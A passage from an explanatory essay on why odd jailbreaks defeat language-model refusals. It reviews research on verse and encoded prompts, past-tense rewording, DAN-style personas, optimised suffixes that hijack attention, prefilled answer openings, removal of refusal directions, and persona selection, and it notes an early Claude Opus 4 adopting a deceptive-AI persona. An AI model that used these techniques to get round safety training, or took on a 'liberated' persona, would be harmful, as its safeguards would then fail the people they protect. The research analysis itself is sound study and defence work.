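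The large differences between developers suggest that verse is a gap training can mostly close. Anthropic's smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was slightly safer when prompted in verse than in prose. We can't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic had trained on poems or on something broader that carried over to poems. These models are also a year old. OpenAI has since reported a rise in refusals for Astra in cybersecurity tests, but that result may not apply to verse.

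Much of the same team then asked which features of a poem matter. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied one open model, Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers to 10% of requests written in prose and 47% of those written in verse. For each poetic device, they took 30 poems paired with prose versions, removed the device from the poems and added it to the prose. Removing rhyme made the model refuse 5 of the 30 poems. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but in all 7 the writer had to replace an explicit harmful word with a milder one to make the rhyme.

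Moving the explicit words from the prose into the poems then changed which requests the model refused, while swapping neutral words had no such effect. The team's published instructions for turning prose into verse also told DeepSeek-R1 to mask the original request. Some of poetry's apparent effect therefore comes from avoiding words that the model has learned to refuse. On a separate set of 20 pairs, the model gave unsafe answers to 7 poems and 6 prose versions.

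This still counts as mismatched generalisation, since the model would have learned to refuse certain words rather than the intent behind them. But it makes the strangeness of verse less important. A plain paraphrase without those words might work nearly as well as a poem, and a poem that kept them might fail.

Sorokoletova and colleagues also examined Qwen's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. A simple classifier using these weights could tell poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but it could tell which requests would get an unsafe answer only about 66% of the time. So a failure to detect that the text is a poem doesn't explain the unsafe answers.

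### Why a more capable model can have a larger gap

If jailbreaks come from $C \setminus R$, making a model better at reading can also make it less safe. The clearest example is the encoding in *Jailbroken*. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read it, so 91% of its answers were unclear and only 3% were harmful. GPT-4 could read it and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. The strongest combination of methods worked 3% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 94% of the time on GPT-4.

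GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at resisting a popular persona wrapper in plain English, which worked 75% of the time on GPT-4 and 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had improved GPT-4's refusals on familiar kinds of prompts, but the model's new abilities let it follow other kinds that safety training had not covered.

Each new form of text that a model can read may combine with the forms it could already read, so the number of cases that safety training must cover grows quickly. Safeguard classifiers face a similar problem, because a small classifier can't detect harm in a message it can't decode, even if the larger model behind it can decode it. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

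On their account, scale does not remove competing objectives either. The training method behind GPT-4 rewarded answers that people preferred, but also penalised the model for drifting too far from its earlier version and for getting worse at predicting pretraining text. Safety therefore always competed with other aims, whatever the size of the model.

However, greater ability could also enlarge $R$, because a better model might recognise the same harmful intent in a new form. The verse results are mixed on this, and differed much more by developer than by model size. On the 1,200 converted requests, GPT-5 gave unsafe answers 6.1% of the time, GPT-5 mini 3.7% and GPT-5 nano 1.5%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may fail to understand the metaphors, or may refuse when a prompt confuses them. But OpenAI's two open models showed the reverse, at 23% for the smaller and 9% for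 the larger, and Google's three models were all between 64% and 67%.

### Testing the view

If gaps in safety training are the problem, a format should stop working once developers have trained on it, while other formats keep working. This has happened repeatedly. There is evidence that Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Of four persona wrappers from JailbreakChat, three never worked on it and the fourth worked 9% of the time, but other methods still worked. Inside two of those wrappers, Claude also failed to answer a harmless question about a mythical creature, so it had apparently learned to refuse the wrapper itself as well as harmful requests.

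GPT-4o followed the same pattern a year later. With meaningless strings that researchers had computed on Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 47% of requests, but GPT-4o answered only 1%. GPT-4o still answered 65% of requests when they were phrased in the past tense, according to the same grader.

The fact that a known attack stops working after training is weak evidence for this view, because nearly any explanation of jailbreaks would predict it. The training's failure to carry over to new forms of attack is stronger evidence, because a model that had learned to refuse harmful intent in general would not need separate training for each tense or punctuation mark.

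Wrappers in plain language are harder for this view to explain. The persona that worked so well on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 was written in ordinary English, and so was the request inside it. In Gasmi and colleagues' test, emotional manipulation was about four times as successful as a simple letter-substitution code, although emotional appeals are much more common in everyday text. If unfamiliar form were the main cause, the code should have done better. The code may have done badly partly because of the jailbreak tax, the drop in answer quality that a jailbreak causes.

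Defenders of the view have two replies. The first is that it was never meant to be the only explanation. *Jailbroken* attributes the success of persona wrappers mainly to competing objectives, since the wrappers consist of detailed instructions that the model is inclined to follow. The second is that a prompt can be unfamiliar as a whole even if every part of it is familiar. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) makes this argument from tests on OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b. A layout contrasting good and bad answers worked in one of seven categories of harm, and adding a demand that the model rate its own confidence raised this to five.

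With only seven categories, each one shifts the success rate by 14 percentage points, and adding an expert persona to the pair made no difference. Shida and colleagues also propose that the extra tasks overload the model and leave it less capacity for judging safety. This differs from a gap in safety training, because a model could be overloaded by tasks it had seen many times in training. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

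The reply about combinations also makes the view harder to refute. Almost any prompt that works contains some combination that was absent from safety training, so supporters of the view can always say afterwards that training didn't cover it. A fair test would measure how far each prompt is from the training examples and use that distance to predict which prompts will work before trying them. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, but they could for a model with published training data, such as Olmo 3.

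Some models also seem to recognise the harm and answer anyway. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion put harmful requests in the past tense to o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, it gave harmful answers to 78% of them according to GPT-4, though often with less useful detail than other models. In the successful cases, the summary of its reasoning typically mentioned that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered because the question was about history. A lack of safety training on past-tense requests doesn't alone explain this, because the model still recognised the danger.

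## The view that the prompt separates recognising harm from refusing

The second explanation of strange jailbreaks is that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps inside the model, and a strange prompt can disrupt refusal while leaving recognition largely intact. It starts from cases where the summary of o1-preview's reasoning mentioned that a request might be harmful but the model answered anyway, so recognising the harm was evidently not enough to produce a refusal.

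Researchers test this view by reading a model's internal states while it processes a jailbreak. This requires access to the model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from fairly small open models.

### Computing a refusal direction

As a model processes a prompt, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates the list at every layer. This list is the model's internal state at that token. It is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space.

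Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that corresponds to refusing. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the internal states for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer and at each chat template token after the request, then kept the one candidate $r$ that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

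Adding the direction to an internal state $x$ is simple: $x' = x + r$. To remove it, the researchers used

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}x),$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. The part in brackets measures how far $x$ extends along the direction. Subtracting it sets that distance to zero and leaves the rest of the state alone.

The team tested 13 open models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing most of a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

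Removing the direction hardly affected the models' other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 90.8% on a test of school mathematics without it and 91.2% with it. A model can evidently lose the tendency to refuse while keeping the knowledge an attacker wants. But the researchers edited the models' internal states directly, so further work is needed to show that a prompt can have the same effect.

### Harm and refusal as separate readings

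Suppose a model's internal state has only two numbers. The first measures how harmful the request appears, and the second measures how strongly the model tends towards refusing. The model refuses whenever the second number is above 2. A plain harmful request produces the state (4, 3), so the model refuses. Adding a strange string to the same request changes the state to (4, 0.5). The request still appears just as harmful, but the second number is now below the threshold, so the model answers.

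The formula for $r$ can't separate harm from refusal when applied to ordinary harmful and harmless requests, because the harmful ones are nearly always the ones a model refuses. In the same example, if harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones (4, 3), the difference between the averages is (4, 3), a mixture of harm and refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

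To distinguish recognising harm from refusing, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They read the internal states of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at two places. At the last token of the request, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful, so the state for a harmful request that the model went on to answer still resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer starts, the states grouped by whether the model refused.

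The models therefore seem to recognise harm by the end of the request and settle on a refusal a few tokens later. Consistent with this, deleting the template tokens after the request lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%, and the other two models' rates by 15 to 17 percentage points.

The researchers also changed these readings, because groupings alone don't show that a model uses them. After each request they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". When they pushed the model's internal state for a harmless request along the harm direction, its answer switched from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction left the answer at "No", although that word also suits a refusal. The harm direction changed the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mostly changed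 how ready it was to decline.

Zhao and colleagues then took prompts that had jailbroken each model and checked whether the harm reading still classed them as harmful. The table shows how often it did.

| Model | Meaningless suffix | Wrapper | Persuasion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 54% | 75% |

The view fits the least readable attacks best. The model almost always still recognised the harm in requests with meaningless suffixes, but it often failed to when the prompt used persuasion, which is written in ordinary language. The view doesn't apply to those failures, because the model didn't recognise the harm.

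Some of the evidence for separation may be weaker than it looks. Zhao and colleagues report that the harm and refusal directions are only slightly similar, at about 0.1 in Llama 2 on a scale from −1 to 1. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) measured a similarly low value and initially concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, but later withdrew the claim. The measurement had used harmless requests that sound dangerous. A small Qwen model refused 59% of these, compared with 8% of ordinary harmless requests, so the supposed refusal direction was partly a response to alarming words. Zhao and colleagues took their refused harmless requests from the same collection. Their experiment with "Certainly" and "No" is harder to dismiss, because pushing along the two directions had opposite effects on the reply.

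### Three jailbreaks, three patterns

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and found a different pattern of harm and refusal readings for each. If all strange prompts worked like the two-number example, they would all leave the harm reading high and the refusal reading low.

The DAN persona matched the example, with a high harm reading and a low refusal reading. Hiding the request in program code lowered both readings, so the prompt looked much like a harmless one. In the third kind of jailbreak, another language model reworded the request repeatedly until a version worked. The harm reading fell and the refusal reading stayed high, yet the model answered.

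The rewording result contradicts the simple threshold. A prompt at (−1, 3) would be well above the refusal threshold of 2, so the model should have refused it. Refusal may need both signals, or the direction that Chua and colleagues measured may be only part of what controls refusal.

Some evidence suggests that the overall refusal reading captures only part of what makes a model refuse. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) studied the same rewording attack in five small open models, using a tool that breaks internal states into many thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one theme. Switching off a single safety-related feature turned as many as 82.5% of refusals into answers. When a reworded request succeeded, other active features suppressed the most important safety features two to four times as strongly as before the rewording, and the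 activity of those safety features fell by up to 80%. A reworded request might therefore suppress a few features that matter for its topic while the overall refusal reading stays high.

Chua and colleagues also took readings during the answer, at the token where the readings peaked for each kind of prompt. Both the harm and refusal readings rose to the level of an ordinary harmful answer for the persona and the reworded requests, but only part of the way for the request hidden in code. Harm that the model hadn't detected in the prompt thus showed up only after it had begun writing the harmful text.

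If the gap between the two readings causes jailbreaks, closing it should prevent them. Chua and colleagues trained both models so that the harm and refusal readings would rise together, in the prompt and in the answer. Across four kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell to a little over a fifth of its original level. The view predicts this drop, but the training also included ordinary examples of refusing harmful requests, which may explain part of it.

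### How a meaningless string captures attention

A model moves information between tokens through attention. Arditi and colleagues used this to explain how one meaningless suffix worked on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The refusal reading stayed high with the random string but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the suffix.

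They then examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. (Heads are the units in each layer that carry out attention.) Normally these heads drew on the harmful request. With the suffix present, they drew on the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal.

That analysis covered one string on one small model. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif did the same kind of work on a larger scale, mostly with Gemma 2 2B, in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). They computed 1,200 suffixes, each for a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes still worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

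To find how the suffixes worked, the researchers blocked attention between different parts of the prompt in 1,000 successful jailbreaks. When they stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly all the jailbreaks failed. Blocking attention between other parts had much less effect. They also copied what the template tokens had received through attention in a successful jailbreak into a failed one, and in most cases the failed prompt then worked.

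Zhao and colleagues found the refusal reading at these same tokens. A suffix comes between the request and the template, and it seems to crowd out the request at the point that determines whether the model refuses.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the crowding with a dominance score. Let $Y_i$ be what token $i$ contributes, through attention, to the last template token at a given layer, and let $Y$ be the sum of all these contributions. The dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is

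$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T} Y_i\right) \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}.$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. If the suffix scores 0.9, it supplies nine tenths of what the last token receives, and the harmful request can supply at most one tenth.

The computed suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as any other text the researchers put in the same place, including random characters, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. Attention capture on this scale is a property of computer-optimised strings, and the experiment gives no reason to think that the demands for odd formatting in prompts like Pliny's have the same effect.

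Suffixes that captured more attention also tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55 at one of the layers where it was strongest, so the two are clearly related, but capture leaves much of the variation in universality unexplained. The relationship held even among prompts the model refused, so it wasn't simply a by-product of the model's decision to answer.

The researchers also weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens, without specifying which text was the suffix. On prompts that had worked 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen 2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1. Scores on ordinary tasks dropped by at most about two percentage points. Capture therefore seems to be a cause of these jailbreaks, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

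### Why the first words of an answer matter so much

A suffix comes just before the answer, and the search algorithm that produces it usually keeps changing the string until the model is very likely to begin with a phrase of agreement. Targeting the opening makes sense because many models can't easily change course later in the answer.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. It also tested how much the opening words alone affect models that have had pretraining but no safety training. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 69% of a set of harmful requests, and Gemma 7B to 85%. When the researchers began each response with a short apology and the start of a refusal, the rates fell to 2% and 1%. The models had learned from pretraining that text which begins by declining a request usually goes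 on declining it.

Safety training can therefore succeed just by making a refusal's opening words more likely. The usual methods do little to train anything beyond those words, because people who write example answers don't normally start to help with a crime and then change their minds. Methods that score the model's own answers have a similar limitation, because a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful openings it would need to recover from.

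The weakness appears when a user writes the first words of the answer and has the model continue, which is possible on open models and through some commercial interfaces. The attack success rate against safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50% as more of a harmful answer was written for them. Ordinary chatbot users can't do this directly, but they can ask the model to start with a particular phrase, which is how the cheerful phrase in *Jailbroken* worked. A required answer format may have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that making a model answer with a single letter is enough to suppress refusal in two open 8-billion-parameter models.

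Kwon examined what happens inside a model when someone supplies an agreeable opening to its answer. In the main experiments, which used a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harm reading at the end of the prompt stayed high, as it had to, because the model processes the prompt before the answer. But the requests the model answered had high harm readings to begin with, so a failure to recognise harm doesn't explain the answers.

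To find out when the model could still be made to refuse, Kwon added the harm direction to its internal states at different points in the answer. Adding it to the supplied opening and roughly the next seven tokens brought refusals back to 42%, about the same as adding it throughout. Adding it to the second half of the answer brought refusals back to only 6%, even at double strength. The period in which adding it is effective is therefore very short, though longer than a single token.

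Kwon then asked whether the agreeable opening switches off a safety mechanism. Blocking attention from the early part of the answer to the opening raised refusals from 3% to 24%. But the same block also cut harmful content from 64% to 25% in a version of the model without safety training, which had no trained refusal to switch off. Most of the opening's effect seems to come from the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text the way it began, with a small further effect from safety training.

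Larger models were somewhat more resistant to the same attack. Refusals fell to 24% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and to 15% for a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model. Both models are still small by current commercial standards.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, identified attention heads responsible for the tendency to continue. In Llama 2 7B, strengthening three "continuation heads" raised the success rate of one jailbreak from 16% to 64%, while strengthening three "safety heads" lowered it to 4%. The two sets of heads look like an internal version of the competing objectives that *Jailbroken* described.

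Different training can make refusal less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. A shallowly trained model also seems to have the information it needs to stop, but it hasn't learned to act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that when the template tokens that introduce an answer are inserted again partway through a harmful one, the model's recognition of harm shows up clearly, even deep into the text.

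### One odd jailbreak, traced step by step

Averages over hundreds of prompts can hide how any one jailbreak works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied a single jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers built a more readable copy of part of the model out of 30 million features and traced how those features influenced one another. They then tested their explanation by changing features in the real model.

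The prompt contained the name of a weapon hidden in a nonsense phrase, with instructions to work out the word and immediately explain how to make the weapon. The model wrote the word, gave one sentence of real but very general information, and then refused to continue. When asked directly how to make the weapon, it refused from the start.

When the model received the direct request, features for the weapon and features for "make" together activated features for making that weapon. Those features then activated features for harmful requests in general, which led the model to refuse.

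The disguised prompt broke this chain early. Separate features each made a few letters of the word more likely, and no feature for the whole word was involved. The model had no internal representation of the weapon until the word appeared in its answer, so it did not recognise the word as dangerous before writing it.

The model still didn't refuse at that point. Its features for harmful requests were only weakly active, apparently because it had not connected the weapon with the request to make one. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated a feature for making the weapon just after the weapon's name appeared, and the model could then refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general never made refusal the most likely outcome.

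The model made the connection only when it restated the task in its own words, and by then it was mid-sentence. It had about a 5% chance of stopping there to refuse. Pressure to stay grammatical and consistent usually kept it writing until the full stop, where features that respond to new sentences helped to trigger the refusal. When the researchers asked for an answer without punctuation, the model tended to continue for longer.

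This case only partly fits the view that the prompt separates recognising harm from refusing. The model first failed to recognise the harm, much as in the jailbreaks that Chua and colleagues hid in code. Recognition and refusal separated only later, when the model had recognised the danger but continued in order to finish a sentence.

A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) complicates this view. The researchers wrote the same word with its letters visibly spaced out and expected a refusal rate between those for the direct request and the successful disguise. Instead, the model seemed to refuse more often than it did for the direct request. It even refused a harmless question about how to detect the weapon, though it answered that question in full when the nonsense phrase hid the word.

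The researchers found this effect by tracing but couldn't explain it that way. They speculated that the spaced-out word resembled jailbreaks the model had learned to refuse in training, but found no direct evidence for this. If they are right, the model treats the two spellings differently because its safety training covered jailbreaks resembling only one of them, which fits the first explanation of strange jailbreaks.

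Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish successes. The method is also much better at showing which features were active than why others were inactive. This is a serious limitation for explaining a jailbreak, in which the refusal features fail to activate.

### How far the view reaches

Later researchers have found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found cones of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model can't do the task. The directions were clearly different, but pushing a model along any of them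 gave much the same trade-off between refusing what it should and refusing too much. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) reports that some of the features behind refusal are redundant, so others may still produce a refusal when one is inactive.

A single refusal reading therefore usefully summarises a more complicated process, but it may fall because a jailbreak has acted on something else. Defenders could also benefit from this complexity, since a model might learn to refuse without relying on one direction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained models to refuse while randomly removing the refusal direction at different layers and tokens. Attack success rates fell by about 95% across four families of open models and six attacks.

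It is less clear whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's *Understanding Jailbreak Success* found that a direction computed from one class of jailbreaks could make quite different classes less effective, which suggests a shared mechanism. Chua and colleagues' three patterns suggest separate mechanisms, at least while the model is reading the prompt. Both could be right if jailbreaks work differently at first but eventually disable some of the same processes in the model.

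None of these experiments examined the internal states of a commercial model released after 2024. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the detailed work on suffixes and supplied openings mostly used models with 1.5 to 8 billion. Refusal may be less fragile in larger models with newer safety training, but outsiders can't check this without access to the models' internal states.

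Even a complete account of the mechanism would not explain why particular words trigger it. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) similarly object in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* that this line of research identifies internal changes that accompany successful jailbreaks but does not explain why trained models remain vulnerable.

Gaps in safety training may partly explain why a model can recognise harm without refusing. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for specific dangers respond mostly to ordinary text, while features for harmful requests in general respond mostly in conversations with an assistant. They suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects them to refusal. If that training makes the connection only for familiar kinds of prompt, an unfamiliar one could activate the knowledge of harm without triggering refusal.

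The way computed strings are found explains much of why they interfere with refusal. An algorithm tried a huge number of strings and kept those that made the model more likely to open with agreement. *Between the Bars* found that such strings are very unlike the text a model normally sees, yet they change its internal states in an orderly way that researchers can partly reproduce without the string.

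Handwritten prompts are not optimised against a model's internal states. The DAN persona lowers the refusal reading while the harm reading stays high, but the readings could be the same whether the model is following a long list of instructions or continuing the speech of a character who never refuses.

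## The view that the prompt calls up a different character

The third explanation of strange jailbreaks is that they make the model write as a character who doesn't refuse. Pretraining teaches a model to write in many voices, and later training favours one of them, a helpful and harmless assistant. On this view, ritual language and invented commands change the kind of text the model is continuing, so a different character becomes the likely speaker.

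### Simulator theory and the Waluigi effect

The idea took shape on online forums under the name simulator theory. To predict internet text well, a model has to predict what a chemist, a troll or the villain of a novel would write next. Simulator theory treats the model's output as a blend of what every speaker who might have produced the text so far would write:

$$p(t \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, p(t \mid c, x)$$

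Here $x$ is the prompt, $t$ is the next token and $c$ is a possible speaker. The weight $p(c \mid x)$ rises when $x$ is the sort of text that usually surrounds that speaker.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce a jailbreak. Suppose a model puts 99% of the weight on an assistant that refuses a harmful request 98% of the time, and 1% on a rebel that refuses it 5% of the time. The model will refuse about 97% of the time. Now suppose the prompt includes a block of ritual text that contains no instructions but is 200 times as common around rebels as around assistants. The rebel's weight rises to 67%, and the refusal rate falls to 36%.

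*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a well-known forum essay from March 2023, applies the theory to jailbreaks. It starts with prompts that praise the model. Describing a character as smart and honest tends to improve the answers, because on the internet such characters are more often right. Giving the character an IQ of 9,000 should make the answers worse, because it suggests bad fiction, in which geniuses make silly mistakes. Adding that the story is true doesn't help, since that sentence could be part of the fiction too. By the same reasoning, a command to enter a mode that doesn't exist could still work by indicating what kind of scene the model is continuing.

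The Waluigi essay, named after the villainous counterpart of the Nintendo hero Luigi, mainly claims that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them, and stories with a hero usually include an opponent. A detailed description of a character also provides most of the information needed to describe its opposite. The essay therefore advises jailbreakers to address the model the way fictional characters address a rebel, and presents DAN as the perfect opposite of ChatGPT.

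The evidence offered for this view is thin. Its author wrote one new jailbreak that asks the model to play a rebellious character, found that it worked, and took this as good support for the view. But the jailbreak could also have worked because the model follows instructions to play a part.

The essay also conjectured that a long conversation would always end with the bad character in control, because a villain can pretend to be good for a while. A commenter answered with an example in which the good character always writes A, the bad one writes A or B with equal probability, and both start out equally likely. Each A then doubles the odds in favour of the good character, and the chance of ever seeing a B is only 50%. The author accepted that the switch isn't inevitable, though both noted that a model with limited memory would lose some of the earlier evidence of good behaviour.

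Pliny's talk of liberating models fits this view, but Pliny's own explanation is closer to the idea of gaps in safety training. According to Latent Space, Pliny introduces "steered chaos" to pull models out of distribution, away from the kinds of text they were trained on. A summary of its interview with Pliny describes dividers and "latent space seeds" as ways to explore a model's internal states efficiently. These are a practitioner's metaphors, and Pliny describes jailbreaking as 99% intuition and bonding with the model. Still, the GPT-4o prompt that VentureBeat printed asked for a "rebel" answer after the divider, so the divider might have worked like a scene break that marks a change of speaker.

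### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, have since stated the idea more carefully in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They say the idea isn't original to them and are unsure how completely it explains what models do.

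Much of the evidence for this view comes from training that unexpectedly changes unrelated behavior. Models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people, and models trained to use archaic bird names stated that the United States has 38 states. These results make sense if training changes the model's picture of who is speaking, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious and someone who uses old bird names may be living in the nineteenth century. The wider malice didn't appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

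Some evidence also comes from inside the models. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled this spreading malice also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Other researchers found directions in models' activations for traits such as "evil", which both prompts and training could strengthen. The effect of prompts is relevant to jailbreaks because they can change only the prompt.

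### Finding the assistant inside a model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, with five prompts for each role and 240 questions per prompt. Another model removed the answers that didn't fit the role. The researchers then averaged the internal states for each role and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most.

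In all three models, that direction ran from theatrical or fantastical roles, such as bard and ghost, to sober ones, such as evaluator and consultant. The models' ordinary voice was close to the sober end. The researchers' experiments used a slightly different direction, which they calculated by subtracting the average state for all the roles from the average state for the ordinary voice. The refusal direction came from the same kind of subtraction.

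Pushing a model away from the assistant along this direction made it take on roles more fully. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but after the push it said it was born in São Paulo. When pushed to the extreme, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose. Many ritual prompts have a similar style, which lends some support to the character view. But here a change in internal state produced the mystical prose, and for the character view to hold, a mystical prompt would have to change the internal state.

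Lu and colleagues have partial evidence for this view. In simulated conversations, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next answer was. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the answers assistant-like, while requests for a particular author's voice or an account of the model's inner experience made them less so. But these last requests openly asked for something unlike an assistant, so the results don't show what effect ornament in a prompt has.

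The researchers also tested 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question from a set that Shah and colleagues had published. With the persona, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the question alone. Pushing the models towards the assistant reduced the harmful answers, mostly without producing refusals. Llama, playing a violent environmental extremist, suggested boycotts where it had suggested vandalism and cyberattacks before.

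A gentler intervention leaves the model alone unless it strays too far:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, $v$ is the assistant direction and $\langle h, v \rangle$ measures how far the state extends along it. If the minimum $\tau$ is 5, the formula leaves a value of 7 unchanged and raises a value of 2 to 5. Applying the formula with the minimum set near the assistant's usual value cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four ordinary tests.

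Movement away from the assistant character therefore seems to cause a good part of these jailbreaks' success, but the character that replaces it also matters. When Qwen first played a role and then received a harmful question, its distance from the assistant was only moderately correlated with harmful answers. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as a demon.

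All of these jailbreaks describe a person in plain English, which is the easiest case for the view. A row of symbols describes nobody.

### Published jailbreaks as training data

Ornaments could still call up a character if a model had been trained on text that used them that way. The internet now contains many jailbreaks, often alongside the answers they produced, so Pliny's name or divider might have become a cue for a "liberated" model.

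In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that this happened to DeepSeek's R1 model. A short prompt that named Pliny and asked the model to liberate itself jailbroke it even with no internet connection. They conclude that R1 had trained on Pliny's public library of jailbreaks, and call the case confirmed data poisoning. But they don't report inspecting the training data or testing the same prompt with another name. The prompt also described the wanted behaviour in plain words, which may have been enough on its own.

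In a similar case with a different cause, Pliny used an 11-word prompt to get obscene song lyrics from Qwen 2.5-Max, an Alibaba model. According to the technology news site The Stack, Pliny said the prompt worked because the model's search tool fetched text that Pliny had put online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classed this as indirect prompt injection but added that the same text could poison a model trained on it.

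Latent Space describes Pliny's divider as so deeply embedded in model weights that it appears unprompted in WhatsApp messages. Even if that's true, it would show only that a model had memorised the divider, not that the divider makes the model less likely to refuse.

The best evidence that a model can pick up a character from published text comes from Anthropic, which knows what it trained its model on. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, which describes how an early version sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research. The company thought this probably happened because it had trained the model on transcripts it had published. Further training on the prompts from that research mostly removed the behaviour, and Anthropic began adding markers to its transcripts so that developers could keep them out of training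 data.

Experiments show that the link between a cue and a behaviour can be quite indirect. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on many statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) discusses a model that imitated Donald Trump in response to the cue "45", which was absent from its training data. "Training data" here presumably means the data for the experiment, since ordinary text often calls Trump the 45th president.

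So the claim about Pliny's name is plausible, but only practitioners have reported it, and without a controlled test. Training on published jailbreaks could also have the opposite effect, making some models more likely to refuse when a prompt contains a well-known divider, because developers use these jailbreaks as examples of what to refuse. Anthropic seems to have done this with Claude v1.3.

### Testing the view

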